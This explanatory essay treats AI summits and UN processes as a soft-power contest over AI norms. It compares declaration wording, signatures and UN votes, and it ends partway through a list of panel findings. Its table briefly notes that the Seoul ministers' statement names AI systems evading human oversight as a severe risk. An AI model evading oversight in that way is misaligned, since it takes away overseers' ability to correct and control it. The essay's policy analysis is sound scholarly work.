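# AI summits and UN processes as arenas of soft-power competition over AI norms

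## Soft power and what states seek from AI rules

No treaty on artificial intelligence binds all the world's states. Since 2023 governments have instead argued over AI at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, in United Nations negotiations and bodies, and in smaller invitation-only groups such as the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies. These meetings mostly produce non-binding declarations, principles and codes of conduct. Even so, the United States, China, the European Union and others have worked hard to get other states to sign the texts they prefer, and commentators often call that effort a contest of soft power.

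### Attraction, payment and threat

The American political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" at the end of the Cold War. In *Soft Power*, Nye (1990) wrote that it is at work when "one country gets other countries to want what it wants", whereas hard power means ordering them to do it. His later book, also titled *Soft Power* (Nye 2004), distinguishes three ways of getting an outcome from others: threatening them, paying them, or attracting them so that they want it too. The first two are hard power. Soft power is therefore narrower than influence, and a state that buys a vote has influence over the voter without having soft power.

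Nye traces a country's soft power to its culture, where others find it attractive; to its political values, when it lives up to them at home and abroad; and to its foreign policies, when others see them as legitimate. He notes that racial segregation at home undercut American soft power in Africa in the 1950s. A lack of soft power can also make it harder to win votes, as in 2003, when the United States could not win the support of Chile or Mexico in the UN Security Council after its policies had made it unpopular.

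The distinction is hard to apply to AI texts because a list of signatories does not show why each state signed. Suppose a state with no chip industry of its own signs a declaration under which developers should test their most capable models before release. Its ministers may have read the evidence on the risks and decided that the rule is right. The sponsor may have offered advanced chips to governments that sign. Or the state may already run its data centres on the sponsor's chips and fear losing the next export licence if it refuses. Only the first of these is soft power. The differences show up later. The persuaded state sets up a testing office and defends the rule even when the sponsor loses interest, the paid state considers a rival's higher offer, and the frightened state drops the rule once it has another supplier.

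The state may also have wanted the rule all along. Nye warns that anyone who measures power by changed behaviour must first know what the other side preferred, or they may be like the rooster who thinks his crowing makes the sun rise.

Setting the agenda and giving aid, both common in AI diplomacy, fit the scheme less neatly. Nye places agenda-setting on the soft side of his spectrum, between payment and pure attraction, because it leads others to drop demands that have come to seem unrealistic. A summit host who leaves a subject off the programme does this without needing anyone's admiration. Nye says Norway's peacemaking has added to its soft power, and he counts economic aid among the causes that make a country attractive. Free training for foreign officials may therefore attract, but it is a payment if given in return for a signature. Public documents rarely show whether there was such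 an exchange.

### What a norm is, and why non-binding texts can matter

States use AI summits and UN processes to compete over norms. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, adopts the standard definition of a norm as an expectation that a group shares about how actors of a certain kind, such as states or companies, ought to behave. A government therefore cannot create a norm just by announcing it. American officials long spoke out against stealing trade secrets by hacking, but on Finnemore's account a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 signed on. She also separates norms from principles, which state a goal without specifying who must do what. "AI should be safe" is a principle, while "Companies that train frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, let a government institute test them before release" could become a norm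 if enough companies and governments came to expect it of one another. Principles are easier to agree on because they leave each party more room to interpret them in its own favor.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Advocates first persuade a critical mass of states. Past that tipping point, which many norms never reach, other states follow quickly, and eventually the norm becomes so familiar that nobody debates it. The paper's main example is women's suffrage, which twenty states adopted between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more adopted in the next twenty years. Late adopters respond to pressure to conform, the wish for international legitimacy and their leaders' self-esteem, so a late signature on an AI declaration is weaker evidence of persuasion than an early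 one.

Non-binding texts can contribute to this process by establishing shared vocabulary. On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI systems. The same day, President Joe Biden signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the same three adjectives in September 2025 for the goals of a new UN dialogue on AI. Later negotiators start from those words, though the shared phrase does not prove that anyone's preferences changed. They can also draw on other wording, such as China's October 2023 proposal, which asked for AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable".

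Voluntary rules also set precedents. Finnemore points out that many professional norms in cyberspace began as best practices before legislators wrote them into law. Voluntary rules shape reputations too, so governments and firms that want to be seen as responsible may follow a rule they dislike.

In *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe describes the summits as pageantry that can hide the absence of enforceable rules, and warns that voluntary commitments let companies pick the ones they like. This is a good objection to treating a declaration as an achievement in itself, but a weaker argument that only binding law counts, because governments evade treaties too. Finnemore's example of this is Saudi Arabia, which is a party to the UN convention against discrimination against women.

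### Choosing the forum

Nye observed in 1990 that political leaders "shop for the forum" that defines an issue in the way that suits them. For AI, they choose mostly by membership. A G7 text needs the agreement of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and China is not a member. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote and most are developing countries, so a government that promises them technology and an equal voice starts with an advantage there. The host of a summit can choose whom to invite.

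Each choice has drawbacks. According to Finnemore, a small, like-minded group can agree on more demanding rules but may become isolated while another group develops competing ones. A new body can concentrate on its subject but lacks the standing of an old one. Many states, especially Western ones, identify with the UN and so feel more bound by norms from a UN expert group than by those of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that includes China and Russia. The venue also affects the content of the rules. When governments addressed exports of internet surveillance tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an arms-export regime with Cold War roots, critics found that the resulting rules favoured security over the needs of researchers.

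Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that there are many frameworks for governing AI but that only a few states are active in the most significant ones. This makes the UN's broad membership especially valuable in AI and gives the states left out good reason to prefer the UN.

### What the main actors want

Under Biden, the United States put safety testing first and worked through allies and existing institutions. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) summarises his executive order on AI as relying on standardised tests, evaluations and reports between agencies. Abroad, his administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and joined work on a Council of Europe treaty.

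President Donald Trump's second administration still aims to lead but has changed the method. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 objects to international efforts that promote "burdensome regulations" or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies among its policy actions. An executive order the same month made exporting American AI a policy goal. The reasoning, as CSIS reconstructs it, is that countries which build on American chips, cloud services and models will also adopt American standards, without a negotiated text. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. This was a break even with Trump's first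 term, when the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich market economies. Whether the new approach is soft power depends on whether a country chooses American systems because it admires them, because Washington subsidises them, or because it has no other supplier.

Nye (2013) recalls in *What China and Russia Don't Get About Soft Power* that Hu Jintao told the Communist Party in 2007 that China needed more soft power, but Nye thought Hu had not understood how to get it. China's basic text on AI is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Its central claim is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or "social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also says that foreign suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming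 exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", language that fits American export controls on chips. The initiative calls for risk-based testing, human control of AI, open-source sharing, and talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan names the UN as the "main channel" and calls on leading AI countries to help poorer ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data sets, which diplomats call capacity-building. A further plan of July 2026 covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Chinese officials present these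 efforts as fairness, but CSIS reads them as a way to blunt American leadership and cultivate soft power while Washington withdraws. Both can be true, and the difference may matter little to developing countries.

The European Union wants to promote its AI Act, which sets binding rules within the bloc. It hopes for what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", in which European rules shape world markets and other governments copy them. When the G7 adopted a voluntary code for AI developers, the European Commission described it in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) as a complement to the Act.

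Britain chose a narrower subject, the safety of frontier AI, on which it could convene others. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's aim as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Ministers also told Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI safety institute. Japan worked through the G7, which it chaired that year. A government spokesman called the resulting code a "great achievement" for Japan that would advance international rule-making, Arab News Japan (2023) reported.

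Many developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific give access to AI priority over the risks of the most advanced systems. On behalf of China and the Group of 77, a negotiating bloc of developing countries, Iraq asked the UN in September 2025 to address gaps in infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. Many governments also insisted on sovereignty and on a say in who would sit on the UN's new scientific panel, while Western states tended to prefer selection on expert merit.

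India shares some of these concerns but has more technology of its own to bargain with. Tran groups it with South Korea and Singapore as "technological swing states", which delay commitments, side with each camp on some issues and mediate between rival rules. Their caution is sensible because nobody knows which suppliers or regulations will prevail, and an early choice could lock a country into the wrong ones. A state that hedges may sign rival texts in the same year without being persuaded by either sponsor.

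### Democratic against authoritarian norms

Western officials and analysts often describe the contest as one between democratic and authoritarian norms. The G7 leaders tied their work on AI to "the rule of law and democratic values". The disagreement is real, since a government that uses AI to watch its citizens will not want the same rules as one whose courts limit surveillance.

If the framing is right, democracies should sign texts with other democracies, and authoritarian governments with China. Texts that both camps endorse should be rare or too vague to bind anyone. A country that remains a democracy should not change sides when it elects a new government. If a country's signatures instead depend on its need for computing power, its reliance on a supplier or the preferences of the party in office, regime type explains less than the framing implies.

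There is reason to doubt that democracies form a single bloc, even before counting signatures. Tran distinguishes a market-led American model, a rights-based European one and a state-led Chinese one. Vocabulary is also a poor guide to where states stand, since China's 2023 initiative lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values.

### Sixteen days in 2023

The rival forums took shape at almost the same time. On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document, so it reached every UN member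 as well as the forum's guests (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

Guterres launched his High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October. He said in the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI expertise was "concentrated in a handful of companies and countries". Verdict reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced his safety institute the same day.

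The G7 leaders issued their principles and code on 30 October, Japan time, as recorded in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). Biden's order and the UN's printed copy of the Chinese initiative carry the same date. The G7 leaders also said they looked forward to the British summit, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The countries attending agreed a declaration on the first day. On the second, a smaller group of governments backed cooperation with companies on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Britain, the United States, eight other countries, the European Union and ten companies, from Amazon Web Services to xAI, but not China.

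## The AI summits: how hosts, wording and signatures shape norms

Governments have held four AI summits: at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The series has no charter, secretariat or voting rules, so each host decides whom to invite, what to call the meeting and what to put in the draft declaration. Guests have less control, but they can ask for changes to the draft, make their own announcements at the summit and refuse to sign the final declaration.

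### The guest list

Rishi Sunak's government invited China to Bletchley over the objections of some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China's attendance also made Britain a more impressive host. When China signed the declaration, the UK government (2023) presented it as a "world-first agreement" among leading AI nations "including the United States and China".

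Through the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), China gained recognition as one of the countries that define AI's dangers, two weeks after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports to China. China gave up little in return. The declaration's 28 countries and the European Union accepted that their policies could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and resolved to work through existing international forums, which for China means above all the UN. The text mentions human rights but not democracy.

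Ten governments and the EU, but not China, backed the second day's statement on safety testing. The leaders of the same ten governments signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. Britain had in effect brought together a broad group to agree that the risks exist and a smaller one to decide what to do about them.

The Biden administration made good use of the audience Britain had gathered. Biden issued his executive order two days before the summit opened. On the opening day, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London, outside the summit, announcing an American counterpart to the safety institute Sunak had announced six days earlier. She also argued that harms already happening deserve as much attention as catastrophic ones.

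### The agenda and the title

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused it on frontier models. South Korea, which hosted the next summit with Britain as co-chair, dropped "safety" from the name and gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. France called its meeting the "AI Action Summit" and devoted most of the programme to access, jobs, energy and what it called public-interest AI. The Paris statement covers safety in half a paragraph, most of which praises the two earlier summits. India's "AI Impact Summit" had seven themes, which the hosts called chakras, and only one concerned whether AI systems are trustworthy.

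Ministers in Seoul said that before the Paris summit they hoped to develop proposals on the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Nobody had to argue against them, because the French agenda did not include the subject. Nye places this kind of agenda-setting between payment and attraction.

US Vice President JD Vance made the change of subject explicit when he told delegates in Paris that he had come to talk "about AI opportunity", not AI safety (transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries' partner of choice, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would favour growth that creates jobs. He also criticised the EU's rules on online content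 and data protection. He tried to attract other countries to the American model by inviting them to follow it "if it makes sense for your nations", but he also turned to hard power, warning that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

Vance did not cause the turn away from safety. Leaders at the Seoul summit were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, eight months before the second Trump administration took office. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the summits' name changes in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), but doubted they were much more than "cosmetic".

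### The draft

By the time leaders arrive, the negotiation is mostly over. The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, but the EU's member states had already voted to endorse the statement on 6 February, as the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records. A year later, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) gave member states a revised Indian draft nine days before the New Delhi gathering. That draft matches the final text almost word for word, with a blank for the number of countries and "A", "B" and "C" in place of their names. A government that objects this late can realistically only sign or stay away.

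The wording of the declarations changed a good deal from host to host. The counts below exclude the EU and other organisations.

| Text | Countries | Catastrophic risk | Inclusion | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 at the summit; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "bridging the digital divide", with help for developing countries | Not mentioned; policies may reflect "national circumstances" |
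| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 10 | Only a "broad range of risks" | A goal alongside safety and innovation | Not mentioned |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 27 | "severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight | Benefits that countries should share "equitably" | Not mentioned; respects "applicable domestic and international frameworks" |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | None; the only risks named are those "to information integrity" | In the title, and in the first priority, "to reduce digital divides" | Not mentioned by name; countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" |
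| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | None; the words "risk" and "safety" do not occur | "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI" | "respecting national sovereignty" |

The hosts' priorities and, from 2025, the American position explain the disappearance of catastrophic risk from the summit texts better than the increase from 28 governments to 90. Larger groups tend to agree on less, but the 28 at Bletchley already included China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Kenya and the United States, and they accepted the strongest warning of all. Developing countries got more of what they had asked for, at least on paper. The Bletchley text treats them mainly as recipients of help with building capacity, whereas the New Delhi text begins with the affordability of AI and access to it.

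### Signing and refusing

The Seoul summit produced three texts. The first two, a declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers, are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. China signed neither. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the ministers' discussion, but gives no reason why China did not sign. The leaders' declaration refers to "democratic values", which may have deterred China, but that cannot explain why it did not sign the ministers' statement, which has no such phrase and which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed.

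Chinese companies did endorse the third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen developers signed it at the summit, including Zhipu AI of Beijing. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025): the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. Three Chinese companies have thus accepted international safety promises from a summit where their government signed nothing. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that seventeen Chinese developers made similar promises at home.

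#### Two refusals in Paris

Reports differ on who signed in Paris. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments, while a list on Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) names Estonia twice and adds fifteen organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published on 11 February lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. It includes China, India, Japan and Canada, but not Britain or the United States.

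In a letter of 24 July 2025 to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) explained why Britain had not signed the declaration. She wrote that the government agreed with much of it, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so sustainability itself was not the obstacle. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* reported that another minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain was siding with Washington.

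The United States gave no formal reason, so its motives can only be inferred. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that American officials disliked the references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vance's speech fits those reports, because he objected to heavy regulation and to ideology in AI, whereas the statement called for avoiding market concentration, protecting gender equality and starting a UN dialogue on AI governance. So does Kratsios's speech a year later, in which he attacked "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and complained that the UN dialogue kept up a mood of fear. If this reading is right, the United States refused for the opposite reason to Britain, which wanted more governance than the text offered.

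The Paris signatures don't fit well with the idea that the contest over AI norms divides democracies from authoritarian states. Japan, Canada and India signed alongside China, while the United States and Britain refused. The United States also changed sides after an election while remaining a democracy. It signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, then refused in Paris three weeks after Trump's inauguration. A defender of the idea can still point out that China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, the most detailed text on severe risks, and that the Paris text was vague enough to suit almost anyone. But two leading democracies found even the Paris text unacceptable, which weakens the second point.

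#### Why Washington signed in New Delhi

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also repeated the offer of American technology he had made at the UN, now backed by an export programme. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out on 21 February 2026, a day later than expected, with the endorsement of both the United States and China.

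The official text from the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains nothing that conflicts with the speech. It does not mention the UN or use the words "governance", "inclusive" or "sustainable", the last two of which had reportedly troubled the Americans in Paris. "Voluntary" occurs ten times. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the summit's projects, such as a charter for spreading access to AI, and so avoid promising to carry them out. The section on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies "that enable innovation", both of which Washington already wants.

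Other phrases suit several governments for different reasons. "Respecting national sovereignty" fits both Kratsios's view that AI governance "must be local" and what China asked of foreign suppliers in its 2023 initiative. American officials can treat affordable access to AI as a reason to buy American systems, while Chinese officials can treat it as a reason for capacity-building. In Finnemore's terms, the text consists almost entirely of principles rather than norms. The American signature therefore does not show that India changed Washington's mind. India may instead have shown diplomatic skill by learning from Paris what to leave out.

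Britain's signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi text has less on global governance than the Paris one, and little on security beyond a remark that understanding the "potential security aspects" remains important. By Twycross's standard, Britain should have refused again. The same Labour government had refused in Paris, so a change of party cannot be the reason. Perhaps ministers had come to care more about being a signatory than about the wording, or relations with India mattered. Britain also made the same choice as the United States at both summits. Two summits are too few to prove that Britain was following the United States, but they make Norris's denial less convincing.

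The number of signatories grew after the summit. India's public broadcaster reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91, with Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala added. The foreign ministry's undated list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel.

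### Pageantry, or promises that companies keep?

Csernatoni's complaint that summit pageantry hides a lack of enforceable rules fits New Delhi well. Fortune described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". One pledge made there would be useful to many people but does not restrain anyone. It was to develop data sets and benchmarks for testing AI in under-represented languages, with "flexibility" in the methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

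The first two summits produced some lasting results, including the International AI Safety Report. Britain announced at Bletchley that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a review of the evidence on frontier AI. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where leaders said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) continued the series. The reports give governments that disagree about regulation a common account of the evidence, though it is difficult to show that any government changed a policy because of them.

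The other is the set of company commitments from Seoul, which come closer to a norm than any of the declarations because they specify who must do what. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out the main terms. Each developer promised to assess its models' risks, to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also promised to publish, by the Paris summit, safety frameworks explaining how they would do this.

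There was already reason to doubt the Seoul commitments. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given Britain's safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). After the Paris deadline, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen companies had not met every part of their Seoul commitments. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them in a statement carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy (2025).

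Compliance later improved. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published nothing: the three Chinese firms, Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. All the Chinese signatories had therefore broken the promise, as had firms from several other countries.

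It is unclear how much of this the summit caused. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and that the Seoul commitments borrowed from them. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks that year, which is consistent with a February 2025 deadline having some effect. Some of the nine might have published anyway, to reassure customers or because regulation was coming.

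A company can publish a framework without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development, and some weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. When the wording is this loose, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores reflect what companies wrote, not what they did. Still, a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

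The frameworks have mattered most where legislators took them up. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. Finnemore described the same path from best practice to law in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that several leading companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds or independent audits. The charge of pageantry is therefore too sweeping for Seoul, where a voluntary promise helped to spread a practice that some governments now require, but it is much closer to the truth for Paris and New Delhi.

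### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety thus returns to the agenda, though only as half of it. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality.

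The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the summit's direction and bring in senior participants. It estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has promised that sponsorship will not influence the agenda or the political outcome, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Consultations with governments, companies, researchers and civil society will take place in the months before the summit. The United Arab Emirates, which signed all the broad summit texts from Bletchley to New Delhi, will host in 2028.

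## The United Nations: universal membership, reports and votes

Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, so no host decides who attends. The Group of 77 includes more than 130 of the 193 members and can win any vote if they vote together. Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, so governments value them mainly for the legitimacy they bring. A state can publicly endorse a draft by co-sponsoring it before the Assembly considers it. If no member asks for a vote, the draft passes by consensus, which is weak evidence of agreement because a government that dislikes the text may stay silent to avoid opposing it alone. Any member can also demand a recorded vote, which shows publicly who supports the draft, opposes it, abstains or does not vote.

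### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States moved first, with resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. It asked states to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and to help developing countries gain access to the technology. China's resolution on capacity-building, 78/311, followed on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. It asked states to share knowledge, training and infrastructure with poorer countries, and called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Both resolutions passed by consensus and left out military uses.

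An American spokesman said at the time that negotiators had shaped the Chinese text to further the approach Washington set out in March, and the Chinese resolution refers back to the American one. China's reasons for backing 78/265 can only be inferred. The text offered developing countries help that China also says they should have, and it created no obligations. Opposing it would have put Beijing at odds with many of the governments it hoped to lead. Chinese diplomats can cite the business clause in 78/311 against export controls on chips, but the United States, a co-sponsor, could accept the clause because it does not mention those controls.

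China's longer list of co-sponsors does not show that its ideas were more attractive, because few governments have any reason to oppose an offer of training and equipment. Because the UN has only 193 members, at least 67 states must have co-sponsored both texts. Those states did not choose between the United States and China, and neither country asked them to in 2024.

### "Governing AI for Humanity"

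The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres had appointed in October 2023, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body's 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister for digital affairs, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired it. Members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, and the Chinese scholars Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan.

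They made seven recommendations:

| Proposal | Purpose |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings |
| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find the gaps |
| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data |
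| Global fund for AI | Help countries that cannot afford computing power, models or data |
| Global AI data framework | Set common principles for the data used to train AI, including where it comes from |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Coordinate this work and report to the Secretary-General |

The Body considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend one at that stage. None of its seven proposals would require governments to let the UN inspect data centres.

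The report's most widely quoted finding is that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, and only seven countries took part in all of them. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles, a Global Partnership on AI declaration, a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting of the Council of Europe treaty, and the Bletchley and Seoul ministerial texts.

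The second figure could not have been higher than seven, because the sample includes a G7 statement. The Body also left out regional initiatives, and China's 2023 initiative is not in the sample either. Even with these omissions, the figure of 118 is significant, because it means that three-fifths of the UN's members had no part in texts that their sponsors describe as global or international. The UN is the one place where all of those countries already have a seat, which is a strong argument for making it the "main channel", as China wants. China can speak on behalf of the 118 but is not one of them, since it belongs to the G20 and signed at Bletchley.

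The number of countries that attended or signed does not measure their influence, however. A country with no data centres gains little control over AI from attending one more meeting. The Body proposed a fund and a capacity network to address this problem, but governments took up other proposals first.

### From consensus to a recorded vote

Three days after the report came out, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York. In it, they committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, but on the proposed fund they only asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options.

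Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, which lasted until August 2025. The resulting resolution, 79/325, provides for a panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core demand for capacity-building. The European Union was pleased with the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence.

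The United States was unwilling to stand alone over AI and let the resolution pass. It did stand alone the same morning on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, when it asked for a vote and lost by 114 to 1.

Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in the Security Council on 24 September and, CSIS reports, dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation". In the same debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, attacked "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

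In February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts Guterres had recommended for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This time the United States demanded a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

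The result embarrassed Washington, but it should be read with caution. The tally includes only 121 of the UN's 193 members. The other 72 neither voted nor abstained, perhaps because their delegates were absent or they did not want to offend either side. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one member, an expert nominated by Russia. Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

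Many governments wanted a scientific body on AI, and the American objection did not change their minds. Supporting the Panel did not mean siding with China. Spain and Costa Rica had steered the resolution that created the Panel, and Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea aligned themselves with an EU statement welcoming the appointments. The division between democratic and authoritarian states therefore explains this vote no better than it explained the signatures in Paris.

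### What the Panel found, and whether it is independent

Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. The report starts from the problem that policymakers need evidence before they act, but may be too late if they wait until it is clear.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise the main findings:

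- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.
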